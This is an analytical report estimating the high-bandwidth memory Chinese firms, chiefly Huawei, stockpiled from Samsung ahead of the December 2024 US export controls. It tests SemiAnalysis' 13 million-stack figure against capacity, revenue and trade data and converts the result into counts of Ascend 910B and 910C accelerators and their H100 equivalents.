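| AI Frontiers | February 2026 | 7 million in December and 6 million earlier, all from Samsung | Purchases, worded as stockpiles | Apparently SemiAnalysis |
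| Epoch AI | 2026 | 13 million | Stacks accumulated before the controls | Apparently SemiAnalysis |

A total of 13 million appears in four of the six rows, but it probably has a single origin.

### Why the breakdowns disagree

Patel and colleagues give three figures, and two more follow by subtraction:

*11.4 million directly from Samsung − 7 million between announcement and compliance = 4.4 million from Samsung at other times*

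*13 million in total − 11.4 million directly from Samsung = 1.6 million by other routes*

The 4.4 million figure probably covers Samsung's sales before December 2024, though Patel and colleagues do not say when their count begins. If it covers only 2024, Samsung sold China about 0.4 million stacks a month from January to November and then more than seventeen times as many in December. If the count began in an earlier year, the increase would be even larger.

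The 1.6 million is harder to interpret, because Patel and colleagues attribute it to "other providers and methods of shipment". Some of it may be SK hynix memory, but "methods of shipment" could also cover Samsung memory that a third company exported. The same article describes one such route, in which the distributor CoAsia and the chip-design firm Faraday supplied China with HBM attached to non-functional chips after the controls began. The 1.6 million could therefore include Samsung stacks, some of which may have arrived in 2025.

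SemiAnalysis' April article does not fit that reading well, because it dates all 13 million stacks to before any ban and counts the later re-exports on top of them. The total did not change in the five months between the two articles, so both probably report the same estimate.

AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung during nine months of warning, and that Chinese companies bought 7 million more in December. That makes 13 million from Samsung alone, 1.6 million more than Patel and colleagues give. AI Frontiers probably subtracted the 7 million from the 13 million total for all suppliers and assigned the whole remainder to Samsung. This mistake is easy to make because the April article names Samsung as the main supplier and gives no separate figure for any other. AI Frontiers also repeats SemiAnalysis' conversion of the total into 1.6 million Ascend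 910Cs. Its 6 million is therefore weak evidence against Patel and colleagues' 4.4 million.

Epoch AI states in a footnote that Chinese companies accumulated all 13 million stacks in "the last few months of 2024". But Patel and colleagues date only 7 million to that period, and Chinese companies had been buying heavily since the start of the year.

CSIS describes the stockpile as a year's supply but doesn't give a production rate to convert that into stacks. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 accelerators in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C, which uses eight stacks. If the rest were 910Bs with four stacks each, and a quarter of all packages failed, as CSIS' sources said of the 910C, a year's production would use about 7.8 million stacks. Patel and colleagues reject another reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips. Even if all of those were 910Cs, they would need only about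 2.1 million stacks at the same failure rate.

The larger figure fits a total of 13 million well. If Huawei received 80% of the stacks, as Epoch AI assumes, it got 10.4 million. Patel and colleagues estimate that it made 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which would have used at least 2.7 million stacks at the same failure rate. That leaves about 7.7 million, almost exactly a year's supply. But the production figures and the 13 million total both come from SemiAnalysis, and nobody outside Huawei knows whether its 2025 plan resembled those production figures. The CSIS account is therefore compatible with the total but doesn't confirm it.

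### Could Samsung have shipped seven million stacks in a month?

Patel and colleagues place the 7 million stacks in the "1-month gap" between the announcement and the compliance date, but a few sentences later they write that Samsung exported as much as possible to China "in that one quarter". The one-month period implies that the rush began when buyers saw the final rule. If the figure covers October to December, Samsung had three months instead of one, and much of the buying came before the announcement.

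A simple formula gives the most that Samsung's factories could have made:

*stacks per month = wafers per month × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per stack*

- **Wafers per month:** TrendForce (2024) put Samsung's capacity for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in HBM, at 120,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. An earlier forecast from TrendForce (2024), published in March, was about 130,000. Samsung itself had planned for 140,000 to 150,000 before deciding to slow down, according to a Korean report that TrendForce relayed.
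- **Dies per wafer:** Epoch AI, in the methodology for its data on AI chip components, uses a standard HBM footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres. If each DRAM die is about that size, a 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 500 of them, after allowing for a 3-millimetre border and the partial dies at the edge.
- **Yield:** I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* carries a TrendForce estimate from May 2024 that 50% to 60% of HBM output was usable. The midpoint gives 275 good dies per wafer.
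- **Dies per stack:** Samsung's 16 GB HBM2E has eight DRAM dies.

The result is:

*120,000 × 275 ÷ 8 ≈ 4.1 million stacks a month*

Across the full range of estimates for the industry's average yield, Samsung could have made at most 3.8 million to 4.5 million stacks in a month. Seven million stacks would take about 1.7 months of its entire HBM capacity. To make them all in one month, Samsung would have needed a yield of 93% and no other HBM customers. HBM2E was an old product by then and may well have had a better yield than the industry average, but even at 80% the monthly maximum would be 6 million.

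Samsung did not have time to make new stacks between the rule's appearance and the deadline. TrendForce reported in March that production takes more than two quarters from starting a wafer to final packaging, so Samsung must have started most of what it shipped in December by about June. After the rule appeared, it could only send finished stacks from storage, complete those already in production, or divert stacks meant for other customers.

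The one-month version therefore depends on how much HBM2E Samsung had already made. The table covers several ways the company could have divided its year-end capacity, on the assumption that it sold none of its inventory before December.

| Share of HBM wafers used for HBM2E | HBM2E output per month | Earlier stock needed to ship 7 million in December | Time to build that stock |
|---|---|---|---|
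| 10% | 0.4 million | 6.6 million | 16 months |
| 25% | 1.0 million | 6.0 million | 6 months |
| 50% | 2.1 million | 4.9 million | 2.4 months |
| 100% | 4.1 million | 2.9 million | 3 weeks |

These are minimum times, because Samsung was still adding capacity during 2024 and was selling HBM2E to China throughout.

Samsung's own plans support the top row. The company forecast in January 2024 that advanced HBM would make up 90% of its HBM sales volume in the second half of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics "HBM Sales Volume Sets Record... 4Q Up 3.5x YoY"*. By July, Samsung expected HBM3E alone to reach 60% in the fourth quarter. If HBM2E had only the remaining 10% of capacity, Samsung could make about 1.2 million HBM2E stacks a quarter, and a surge of 7 million would have required well over a year of hoarding.

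But Samsung may have kept more of its lines on HBM2E than planned, because it was struggling to qualify its newer memory with Nvidia and Chinese customers wanted HBM2E. A quarter of its year-end capacity, running all year, would have produced about 12.4 million stacks, more than the 11.4 million that Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold to China. The annual total is much easier to believe than the December figure.

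Even then, Samsung would have had to hold about 6 million unsold stacks at the end of November. Chinese companies had been trying to buy its HBM for most of a year, so it is not clear why they would have left so much in its warehouses. They might have ordered memory for delivery in 2025 and asked Samsung to ship it early, or a distributor might have been holding stacks that SemiAnalysis counted only when they crossed the border. No published evidence supports either explanation. Sales of 7 million stacks would be easier to explain if they were spread over a quarter, because they would take about 57% of Samsung's year-end capacity for those three months, though that is still a very large share for an old product.

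An estimate of Samsung's actual supply gives a similar answer. Chiang and Strom reported in *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025* that industry observers put Samsung's HBM supply at just over 2 billion "GB" in the fourth quarter of 2024. The unit must be gigabits, because 2 billion gigabytes would have cost at least $24 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the entire world market that quarter was $7.5 billion. The $24 billion figure assumes $12 per gigabyte, the low end of Epoch AI's price range for HBM2E.

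Seven million 16 GB stacks contain about 0.9 billion gigabits, a little under 45% of Samsung's supply for the quarter. The same observers thought Samsung might supply only about 1 billion gigabits in the first quarter of 2025, when it could no longer sell HBM directly to China. That would be a fall of 1 billion gigabits, equivalent to 7.8 million HBM2E stacks. A figure of 7 million would be about right if lost Chinese sales caused the whole fall, but Samsung's HBM3E shipments were also falling. The true figure may therefore be below 7 million, though the supply estimates are rounded too coarsely to show by how much.

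### What the memory would have cost

AI Frontiers' valuation of more than $1 billion is at least $143 a stack if 7 million stacks were bought. Epoch AI uses a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte. At that price, a 16 GB stack is worth $192 to $240, and 7 million stacks are worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion.

Samsung does not publish its HBM revenue, but other companies' figures give a range. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Revenue Drops 5.5% in the First Quarter of 2025* (2025), SK hynix's DRAM revenue fell 7.1% to $9.72 billion that quarter, so it had been about $10.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024. HBM made up 40% of that, or $4.2 billion. Subtracting this from Epoch AI's world total leaves $3.3 billion for Samsung and Micron together. Micron's HBM revenue first exceeded $1 billion in the quarter that ended in February 2025, so Samsung's was probably between $2.3 billion and $3.3 billion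 in the last quarter of 2024.

Seven million stacks would account for 30% to 43% of that revenue at AI Frontiers' minimum price, and 41% to 73% at Epoch AI's prices. Analysts cited in The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* (2025) put China's usual share of Samsung's HBM sales at about 20%, and one of Reuters' sources put it at 30% for the first half of 2024. A rush before the deadline would raise the share, perhaps by a lot. But the upper part of the range would leave Samsung with very little revenue from HBM3 and HBM3E, which both cost more per gigabyte.

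The same method gives a rough check on the total for the whole year, without relying on SemiAnalysis' count. If Samsung had the same share of the world market throughout 2024 as in the fourth quarter, it earned $5.5 billion to $7.9 billion of the $18 billion that buyers spent on HBM. If Chinese buyers accounted for 20% to 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue, they spent $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion, enough for between 5 million and 12 million stacks at Epoch AI's prices. Patel and colleagues' 11.4 million is near the top of that range.

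Epoch AI also estimated how much HBM Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used each quarter and subtracted that from world supply. This left 36% of supply, worth about $2.65 billion, in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 15%, or $940 million, in the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI thinks it would be surprising if the large remainder were only noise in the model, and notes that it coincides with the reports of Chinese stockpiling.

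If lower Chinese purchases account for the whole $1.7 billion drop, China bought about 7 million to 9 million more stacks in the fourth quarter than in the next one. This is the best outside support for SemiAnalysis' figure, but it covers the whole quarter and doesn't show that the stacks were bought in December.

The comparison with the previous quarter is less favourable. Epoch AI's four companies used 64% to 68% of the world's HBM throughout 2024, so the unexplained share was already at least 32% in the third quarter, worth $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion. The increase to $2.65 billion would buy between 4 million and 6 million additional HBM2E stacks if all of it went to China. The unexplained share also includes purchases by other chip designers, memory in storage elsewhere and errors in the estimates of both supply and demand. Epoch AI advises caution about estimates for single quarters.

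### Samsung's results

Samsung (2025) reported fourth-quarter 2024 revenue of 30.1 trillion won (about $21 billion at the time) for its chip division and said that higher HBM sales had helped its memory business set a fourth-quarter record. Even an extra $1.7 billion of HBM sales would have been only 8% of the division's revenue, so a rush on the scale that Patel and colleagues describe could easily go unnoticed in the published accounts.

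The earnings call in January 2025 was more informative. The Korea Times' *Samsung earnings sink amid slow transition to AI chips* reported that HBM revenue had grown to 1.9 times the previous quarter's. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E* (2025) gives the same multiple but compares revenue with a year earlier. The quarterly comparison is more likely to be correct. Epoch AI estimates that the world market tripled between the first and last quarters of 2024, so if Samsung's revenue had grown to 1.9 times over a full year, its market share would have fallen sharply.

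On that reading, Samsung's HBM revenue grew by between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion from the third quarter to the fourth, which is close to the value of 7 million stacks. But Korea JoongAng Daily also reports that HBM3E shipments overtook HBM3 shipments during the fourth quarter, so the newer memory probably contributed some of the growth.

Samsung said on the call that its HBM revenue was "slightly lower" than it had expected, and it blamed geopolitical issues and customers' plans to switch to an improved version of HBM3E. A December rush of Chinese orders before the deadline should have pushed revenue above the forecast. Samsung may have already counted on large Chinese orders in its forecast, or the rush may have made up for most of a worse shortfall in HBM3E. The rush may also have been smaller than SemiAnalysis thinks.

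Samsung then warned that HBM sales would be weak in the first quarter of 2025. Kim Jae-june, an executive vice president of its memory business, attributed this to US export restrictions and to major customers waiting for improved chips, which Samsung planned to launch in March. The wait for improved chips had little to do with China's stockpile. Nvidia's chief executive had said earlier that month that Samsung needed a new design before it could supply his company.

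As expected, Samsung's DRAM revenue fell that quarter, by about $2.1 billion (19%) to $9.1 billion. TrendForce attributed the drop mainly to the end of direct HBM sales to China and much lower shipments of HBM3E. Prices of ordinary DRAM were also falling, which hurt every manufacturer. If Samsung's revenue had fallen only as fast as SK hynix's, it would have been $1.3 billion higher. That difference would pay for 5.5 million to 7 million HBM2E stacks if it came entirely from lost sales to China, but the number would be smaller because some of it came from lower HBM3E shipments.

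Samsung's results are therefore consistent with sales of several million stacks to China in the fourth quarter. They are consistent with 7 million only if the HBM3E problem was fairly minor, and neither Samsung nor TrendForce described it that way.

### What trade statistics can show

Exports of seven million stacks in four weeks should show up in South Korea's export figures, which are unusually detailed. The closest category in those figures is multi-chip packages, which combines HBM with memory for phones.

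KED Global's *SK Hynix’s HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025) used these figures to track exports from the towns where each company has its plants. Exports from Samsung's locations fell 62.3% between December 2024 and January 2025. Those from SK hynix's fell 29.8%, or 19.3% after adjusting for the number of working days. Samsung sold far more HBM to China than SK hynix did, so a December rush could explain its steeper fall, but so could Samsung's customers holding off on buying HBM3E until the new version was ready.

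Export figures by destination do not show how many stacks China bought. Korean exports of multi-chip packages to Taiwan, where TSMC packages Nvidia's processors, fell from $2.03 billion to $994 million over the same month, so Taiwan accounted for much of the total decline. KED Global gives no figure for China, and even that figure would include phone memory.

South Korea exported $141.9 billion of chips in 2024, according to KED Global's *Korea’s 2024 exports hit all-time high, driven by chips, shipments to China*. Asia News Network's *South Korea’s chip exports to China slow amid surge in Taiwan shipments* puts mainland China's share at 33.3% and Hong Kong's at 18.4%, with much of the Hong Kong trade believed to continue to the mainland. Together they received about $6.1 billion of these chips in an average month. Seven million stacks worth $1 billion to $1.7 billion would have added 16%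 to 28% to a normal December. Monthly export data by destination could show a jump of that size, but annual shares cannot, and neither would identify the chips as HBM.

Hong Kong's trade data make a December rush through the city look improbable. The volume of its imports from South Korea was 13.8% lower in December 2024 than a year earlier, according to the Hong Kong government (2025), after a rise of 7.2% in November, according to its previous release (Hong Kong government, 2025). Korean chip exports to Hong Kong averaged about $2.2 billion a month. If most of the 7 million stacks had passed through the city in December, they would have raised those exports by roughly half or more, and total imports from South Korea would have been unlikely to fall. However, the import figures cover all goods, so a collapse in some other product could have hidden the memory. They also exclude any stacks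 that Samsung sent straight to the mainland.

Customs records from mainland China and Taiwan have the same problem as Korea's. The international six-digit tariff code covers all memory chips, so records at that level would not separate HBM from the far larger trade in ordinary memory. Invoices or shipping records from Samsung and its distributors would be much better evidence.

### How far to trust SemiAnalysis

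Patel and colleagues present the figures of 11.4 million and 7 million as fact, without explaining how they arrived at them or giving a margin of error. The later part of their article is available only to paying subscribers, and the charts credit SemiAnalysis itself. The firm may rely partly on Korean customs data. In August 2026 DIGITIMES reported that a SemiAnalysis product called ChipBook had used South Korean exports to follow HBM shipments to Malaysia and Taiwan. If the firm used the same approach for 2024, its estimate would depend heavily on how much of each month's multi-chip exports it judged to be HBM.

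SemiAnalysis sells research to people who want numbers that nobody else has. In the article that contains the 7 million figure, it also argues that the United States should allow no HBM into China, and calls for closer work with South Korea on enforcement and for restrictions on CXMT. A huge last-minute purchase would help that argument. This is a reason to want to see how SemiAnalysis calculated the number, though it does not mean the firm inflated it.

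Some of SemiAnalysis' other claims have held up. Its April article correctly named TSMC and Samsung as suppliers for the 910C, as teardowns later showed. Epoch AI also calculated TSMC's 2025 output of 3-nanometre wafers from the company's published revenue, and its results were only 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis' for each quarter. This suggests that SemiAnalysis' industry research is generally good, but HBM sales to China are harder to check because no company reports them, whereas TSMC reports its revenue from 3-nanometre wafers every quarter.

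However, Patel and colleagues misdescribed which memory the December rule covered and left it unclear whether the surge lasted a month or a quarter. When Wccftech covered SemiAnalysis' April article, Samsung gave its usual answer about complying with US export rules and neither confirmed nor denied any quantity.

### A reasonable range

China probably bought 7 million to 14 million stacks from all suppliers by the compliance date, including 6 million to 12 million from Samsung. About 75% confidence in the overall range seems fair. The lower end reflects Samsung's likely HBM revenue and China's usual share of it. The upper end allows for SemiAnalysis' total of 13 million being slightly too low. That total is possible but near the top of the range, so calculations that start from it are more likely to overstate China's supply than understate it.

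Samsung probably sold between 3 million and 8 million stacks to China in the last quarter of 2024 (about 70% confidence). Seven million is a credible high estimate for the quarter. There is perhaps a 20% chance that Samsung sold that many in December alone, because it would have had to start the month with several million finished or nearly finished stacks that its Chinese customers had not yet taken.

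## How many accelerators could the memory support?

A short formula turns a number of stacks into a number of accelerators:

*accelerators = stacks available to the maker × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator*

With 1 million stacks, a packaging yield of 75% and eight stacks per accelerator, a company gets 93,750 working accelerators. The number of stacks per accelerator comes from Huawei's specifications. The yield and Huawei's share of the memory are much less certain, and the best-known published result omits both.

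### Four stacks for a 910B, eight for a 910C

Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ascend to Science*, a study from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, give the 910B 64 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 TB a second. Dividing these by the capacity and bandwidth of one Samsung HBM2E stack gives two estimates:

*64 GB ÷ 16 GB = 4 stacks*

*1,600 GB/s ÷ 410 GB/s ≈ 3.9 stacks*

The capacity and bandwidth imply the same number of stacks, as they should if the memory is HBM2E. With Samsung's HBM2, the capacity would imply eight stacks and the bandwidth only about five. The method also works for the original Ascend 910 of 2019, whose 32 GB of memory and 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth both fit four stacks of HBM2.

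Each of the 910C's two logic dies has as much memory as a 910B. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on programming the chip, gives the total bandwidth as 3.2 TB per second. This capacity and bandwidth suggest eight stacks, and Huawei's paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) confirms that the two dies share eight.

Some listings nevertheless describe the 910C's memory as HBM3. One is evokernel-specs' *昇腾 910C*, an unsigned specification page that also gives the chip four stacks. Dividing the bandwidth by eight is a quick check:

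*3,200 GB/s ÷ 8 = 400 GB/s per stack*

This is almost exactly the speed of HBM2E and about half the top speed of HBM3. Going by the specifications in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Nvidia's A100, which uses HBM2E, also gets 400 GB a second from each 16 GB of memory, while the H100 gets 670 GB a second from the same amount of HBM3.

Four stacks would each have to deliver 800 GB a second and hold 32 GB. HBM3 is fast enough, but its stacks held only 16 or 24 GB. These figures don't rule out eight HBM3 stacks running at half speed, though Huawei would have had little reason to pay for them. TechInsights found HBM2E when it took the chip apart, and TechPowerUp's *Huawei Prepares 6 nm Ascend 920C Accelerator* (2025) described HBM3 as an upgrade for a later model.

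### Where the figure of 1.6 million comes from

The conversion of 13 million stacks into 1.6 million 910Cs, which SemiAnalysis and Patel and colleagues both give, is a single division:

*13,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1,625,000*

For Huawei to make that many, every package would have to work, every stack in China would have to reach Huawei, and Huawei would have to make no 910Bs. Patel and colleagues also leave out losses when they convert China's own future HBM. They expect about 2 million stacks to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, but at eight stacks each, 2 million stacks would make only 250,000 even with no losses. Yet their article assumes lower packaging yields in China than at TSMC and other leading companies.

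AI Frontiers estimates that 7 million Chinese-made HBM stacks would be enough for about 600,000 chips, assuming eight stacks per chip and a 70% packaging yield. But for the Samsung stockpile, it repeats the figure of 1.6 million chips, which doesn't allow for packaging losses. Applying the same 70% yield to the 13 million Samsung stacks gives about 1.14 million 910Cs, almost half a million fewer. AI Frontiers also counts Baidu's share of the memory as Huawei's.

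### How many packages fail?

The 75% yield is the rough share of 910Cs that survived advanced packaging in early 2025, according to CSIS's industry sources. The same analysis gives a separate yield for SMIC, where 20% of logic dies were fully functional. SMIC's low yield wastes silicon but not memory, as long as testing catches the bad dies before packaging.

The 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.14 million working 910Cs at the 70% yield that AI Frontiers uses, or 1.30 million at Epoch AI's 80%. Each percentage point of yield adds about 16,000 chips. At 75%, Huawei uses up 10.7 stacks for every 910C that works.

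CSIS gives no packaging yield for the 910B. It should be easier to assemble than the 910C because it has half as many parts (one logic die and four memory stacks). If each part were equally likely to cause a failure, and failures were independent, a 75% yield for the 910C would imply about 87% for the 910B (the square root of 0.75). Real failures are probably not independent, since a warped interposer can ruin several connections at once. Using 75% for both chips therefore slightly understates the 910B's yield.

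### Recalculating the total

The table changes the assumptions one at a time and then together. The rows with both chips use the mix from SemiAnalysis' April 2025 article, which divides Huawei's TSMC-made dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

| Assumptions | 910Bs | 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million stacks, no losses (the published result) | none | 1.63 million |
| Samsung's 11.4 million direct sales only, no losses | none | 1.43 million |
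| 13 million stacks, 80% to Huawei, no losses | none | 1.30 million |
| 13 million stacks, 75% yield | none | 1.22 million |
| 13 million stacks, 70% yield | none | 1.14 million |
| **13 million stacks, 80% to Huawei, 75% yield** | **none** | **0.98 million** |
| 11.4 million stacks, 80% to Huawei, 70% yield | none | 0.80 million |
| 13 million stacks, no losses, both chips | 0.90 million | 1.18 million |
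| 13 million stacks, 80% to Huawei, 75% yield, both chips | 0.54 million | 0.71 million |

The row in bold is the most useful estimate if the 13 million figure is right, though that figure may well be too high. If China bought 7 million to 14 million stacks, Huawei would have enough memory for about 525,000 to 1.05 million 910Cs, assuming the same share and yield.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share is 80%, which leaves 2.6 million stacks for other Chinese companies to use in their own accelerators. Huawei can make fewer accelerators as a result, but those stacks still add to China's total output.

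Making 910Bs raises the number of chips because each needs half as much memory as a 910C. If all 13 million stacks went to Huawei and 75% of packages worked, the mix in the table would produce about 1.56 million accelerators. That is close to the published 1.6 million, but more than two-fifths of the 1.56 million would be 910Bs.

Epoch AI counts about 300,000 910Bs and 890,000 910Cs, including chips still to be made. It uses the same 80% share as the table, but a slightly better yield and fewer 910Bs.

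Huawei's deployment figures can't yet show which row is closest. The online reference page *Ascend 910* reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its largest 910C systems by September 2026. Each holds up to 384 chips, so a thousand full systems would contain 384,000. Huawei may also have sold many 910Cs in smaller systems.

### Were there enough logic dies?

CSIS's government sources said that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei, against the 2.9 million that Patel and colleagues count. Both chips use four stacks for each logic die, so the amount of memory needed doesn't depend on the mix:

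| TSMC-made dies | Matching stacks | 910Cs before losses | 910Cs at 75% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 8 million | 1.00 million | 0.75 million |
| 2.9 million | 11.6 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |

The figure in the second row is very close to the 11.4 million stacks that Samsung reportedly sold directly to China. Packaging failures don't affect the match, because each failed package destroys dies and stacks in the same proportion.

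Huawei may have planned its memory purchases around the number of dies it had. If it had 2.9 million dies and doubted that it could get more from TSMC, it would have known that it needed 11.6 million stacks, four for each die. This would help explain why Chinese buyers wanted so much HBM2E.

But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because SemiAnalysis produced both numbers. If its analysts used the supply of dies to help estimate the supply of memory, or the reverse, the two would agree even if both were wrong. The match also depends on which figures one picks. Huawei's assumed 80% share of the 13 million stacks is 10.4 million, enough for 2.6 million dies. If Huawei had the 2 million dies that CSIS reported, it would have had 2.4 million stacks left over. CSIS said "more than" 2 million, though, so its count doesn't contradict the higher one.

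The counts also don't show how many dies worked. CSIS and SemiAnalysis both convert them into accelerators as though all did. For comparison, CSIS notes that only about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were defect-free when the company moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020.

A manufacturer can sometimes still use a defective die by switching off the faulty part. Xue and colleagues list 20 main computing cores for the 910B and 25 for each 910C die, while Huawei's paper gives 24 for each 910C die. Huawei may therefore have used the dies with more defects in 910Bs.

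SMIC could have made up a shortage of TSMC dies. Using the 2.4 million leftover stacks would have taken another 600,000 dies. CSIS estimates that about 80 Ascend dies fit on a wafer and that 16 of them work, so SMIC would have needed 37,500 wafers, or a little under two months of its 7-nanometre output at the time. SMIC also makes phone processors and other chips on those lines, so making the dies would have taken longer, but it was feasible within a year. Patel and colleagues were much more optimistic, forecasting enough SMIC dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

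It is less clear how many good Ascend dies SMIC delivered. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, raises the possibility that TSMC made nearly all the dies in the 910B and 910C, and that SMIC made few or none. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies.

If SMIC contributed very little, Huawei would have had enough logic dies for about 0.75 million to 1.09 million working 910Cs and, on the bold row's assumptions, enough memory for about 0.98 million, so either part could have run out first. Patel and colleagues' argument that memory was the tighter limit therefore depends on SMIC having increased production roughly as they forecast.

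### What is a 910C worth?

On paper the 910C is not far behind Nvidia's H100, and it has more memory:

| | 910B | 910C | H100 | 910C relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 295 trillion | 758 trillion | 989 trillion | 77% |
| Memory | 64 GB | 128 GB | 80 GB | 160% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 96% |

The computing speeds for the two Ascend chips are the peak values that Xue and colleagues list. SemiAnalysis' figure for a 384-chip system implies a slightly higher speed for each 910C, about 780 trillion operations a second. The H100 can also compute directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which roughly doubles its speed. The 910C can't, but it can double its speed by using 8-bit integers if engineers first convert the model.

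The usual estimate of real performance is much lower. CSIS and McGuire both report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found the 910C to be about 60% as fast as an H100 at running models. This figure is poorly sourced. Qi, in Hong Kong's The Standard, traced it to an article on a WeChat account called AGIHunt, which put the chip's performance at "up to" 60%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* took it from a post on X by Yuchen Jin, who attributed it to developers' experience and added that hand-written code gave better results. The WeChat article therefore gives 60% as a maximum, while Jin's post implies that the chip can exceed it, and neither describes the test.

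Huawei's paper contains a proper benchmark, and its result is close to 90%. The engineers ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the chips. They used 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate replies, and compared the output with published results for Nvidia hardware:

- **Processing prompts:** each 910C handled 5,655 tokens a second, against 6,288 for an H100.
- **Generating replies:** each 910C produced 1,943 tokens a second, against 2,172 for an H100. The 910C produced each user's tokens slightly faster but served fewer users at once.

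The 910C reached 72% of DeepSeek's best published figure for the H800, Nvidia's modified H100 for China, when processing prompts, and 84% when generating replies. Huawei had good reason to choose a favourable test, and its engineers had tuned their software for this one model. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of what experts can get from the chip than of what an ordinary customer would get.

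Software probably explains much of the gap between 60% and 90%. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing only the program that served a model made the same Nvidia system almost five times as fast. Most AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and developers have to adapt it to CANN, Huawei's less mature equivalent. Many companies run their models with a program called vLLM, and the Ascend version is a separate plugin that rewrites large parts of it. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the plugin supports only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, and that these change from version to version. An operator with a new or unusual model may have to wait for support or write the missing code.

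Comparing only computing speed undervalues the 910C in some respects. The speed of text generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is nearly equal for the 910C and the H100. The 910C also has more memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 671 GB, so storing the model alone requires nine H100s but only six 910Cs.

Huawei also connects its chips into large systems. SemiAnalysis calculated that one with 384 chips has almost twice the computing speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but uses 4.1 times as much power. SemiAnalysis does not think power is a serious constraint in China.

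The value of the 975,000 or so 910Cs in the bold row therefore depends on the measure:

| Measure | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 930,000 |
| Huawei's DeepSeek-R1 benchmark | about 880,000 |
| 16-bit computing speed | 750,000 |
| The reported 60% | 585,000 |

A count that includes 910Bs can be more misleading. A 910B has only 30% of an H100's computing speed, and it provides less computing speed per memory stack than a 910C. With the same memory and yield, the mix in the table's last row has 28% more accelerators than the bold row but about 6% less total computing speed.

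These conversions apply to running finished models. Training a new model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and Ascend chips have done much worse at that. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

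## How long could the stockpile last?

How long the stockpile could last depends on how fast Huawei uses the memory. Five million stacks would last less than eight months at the production rate Patel and colleagues forecast for 2025, but more than two years at the rate a senior US official gave Congress in June 2025. Both figures assume that a quarter of packages fail. CSIS's estimate that Huawei had at least a year's supply could therefore describe very different quantities of memory.

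### Use in 2024 and 2025

Patel and colleagues' output figures (507,000 Ascends in 2024, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs) give a year-by-year account of use. If all the others were 910Bs, the finished chips contained:

*2024: 507,000 × 4 ≈ 2.0 million stacks*

*2025: (653,000 × 8) + (152,000 × 4) ≈ 5.8 million stacks*

The 2024 figure is a minimum, because any 910Cs that Huawei made that year would have needed twice as much memory. The two years total about 7.9 million stacks, and packaging failures add to that. The table shows how much of the reported 13 million would have remained at the end of 2025.

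| Packaging yield | Stacks used in two years | Left if Huawei got all 13 million | Left if Huawei got 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | 7.9 million | 5.1 million | 2.5 million |
| 80% | 9.8 million | 3.2 million | 0.6 million |
| 75% | 10.5 million | 2.5 million | None (0.1 million short) |
| 70% | 11.2 million | 1.8 million | None (0.8 million short) |

Patel and colleagues nevertheless expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. They also thought that memory was already limiting production, and wrote that with enough of it Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year instead of 805,000. The extra 370,000 chips would have needed at most 3 million stacks before losses. But 5.1 million stacks would have been available if none had been lost and Huawei had held all the memory. The forecast makes sense only if much of the memory had been lost or was out of Huawei's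 reach.

### Where the other five million stacks could have gone

Packaging losses alone would explain the gap only if about 40% of Huawei's packages had failed, compared with the 25% that CSIS's sources reported. At a 40% failure rate, Huawei would have used all 13 million stacks by the end of 2025.

Some published yields for the 910C are much lower than that, but they appear to be yields for making the logic dies. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cites Mizuho Securities' estimate of about 30%, and Tsai and Li, writing for DIGITIMES, cite the Financial Times' estimate of nearly 40%. Both link the figure to SMIC's 7-nanometre process. If the packaging yield were 40%, Huawei would have used almost 20 million stacks in two years, far more than anyone thinks China bought.

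Other companies used some of the memory too. The market research firm IDC counted 1.65 million AI accelerators shipped by Chinese companies in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei shipped about 812,000, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped 265,000. Cambricon shipped 116,000, as did Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin.

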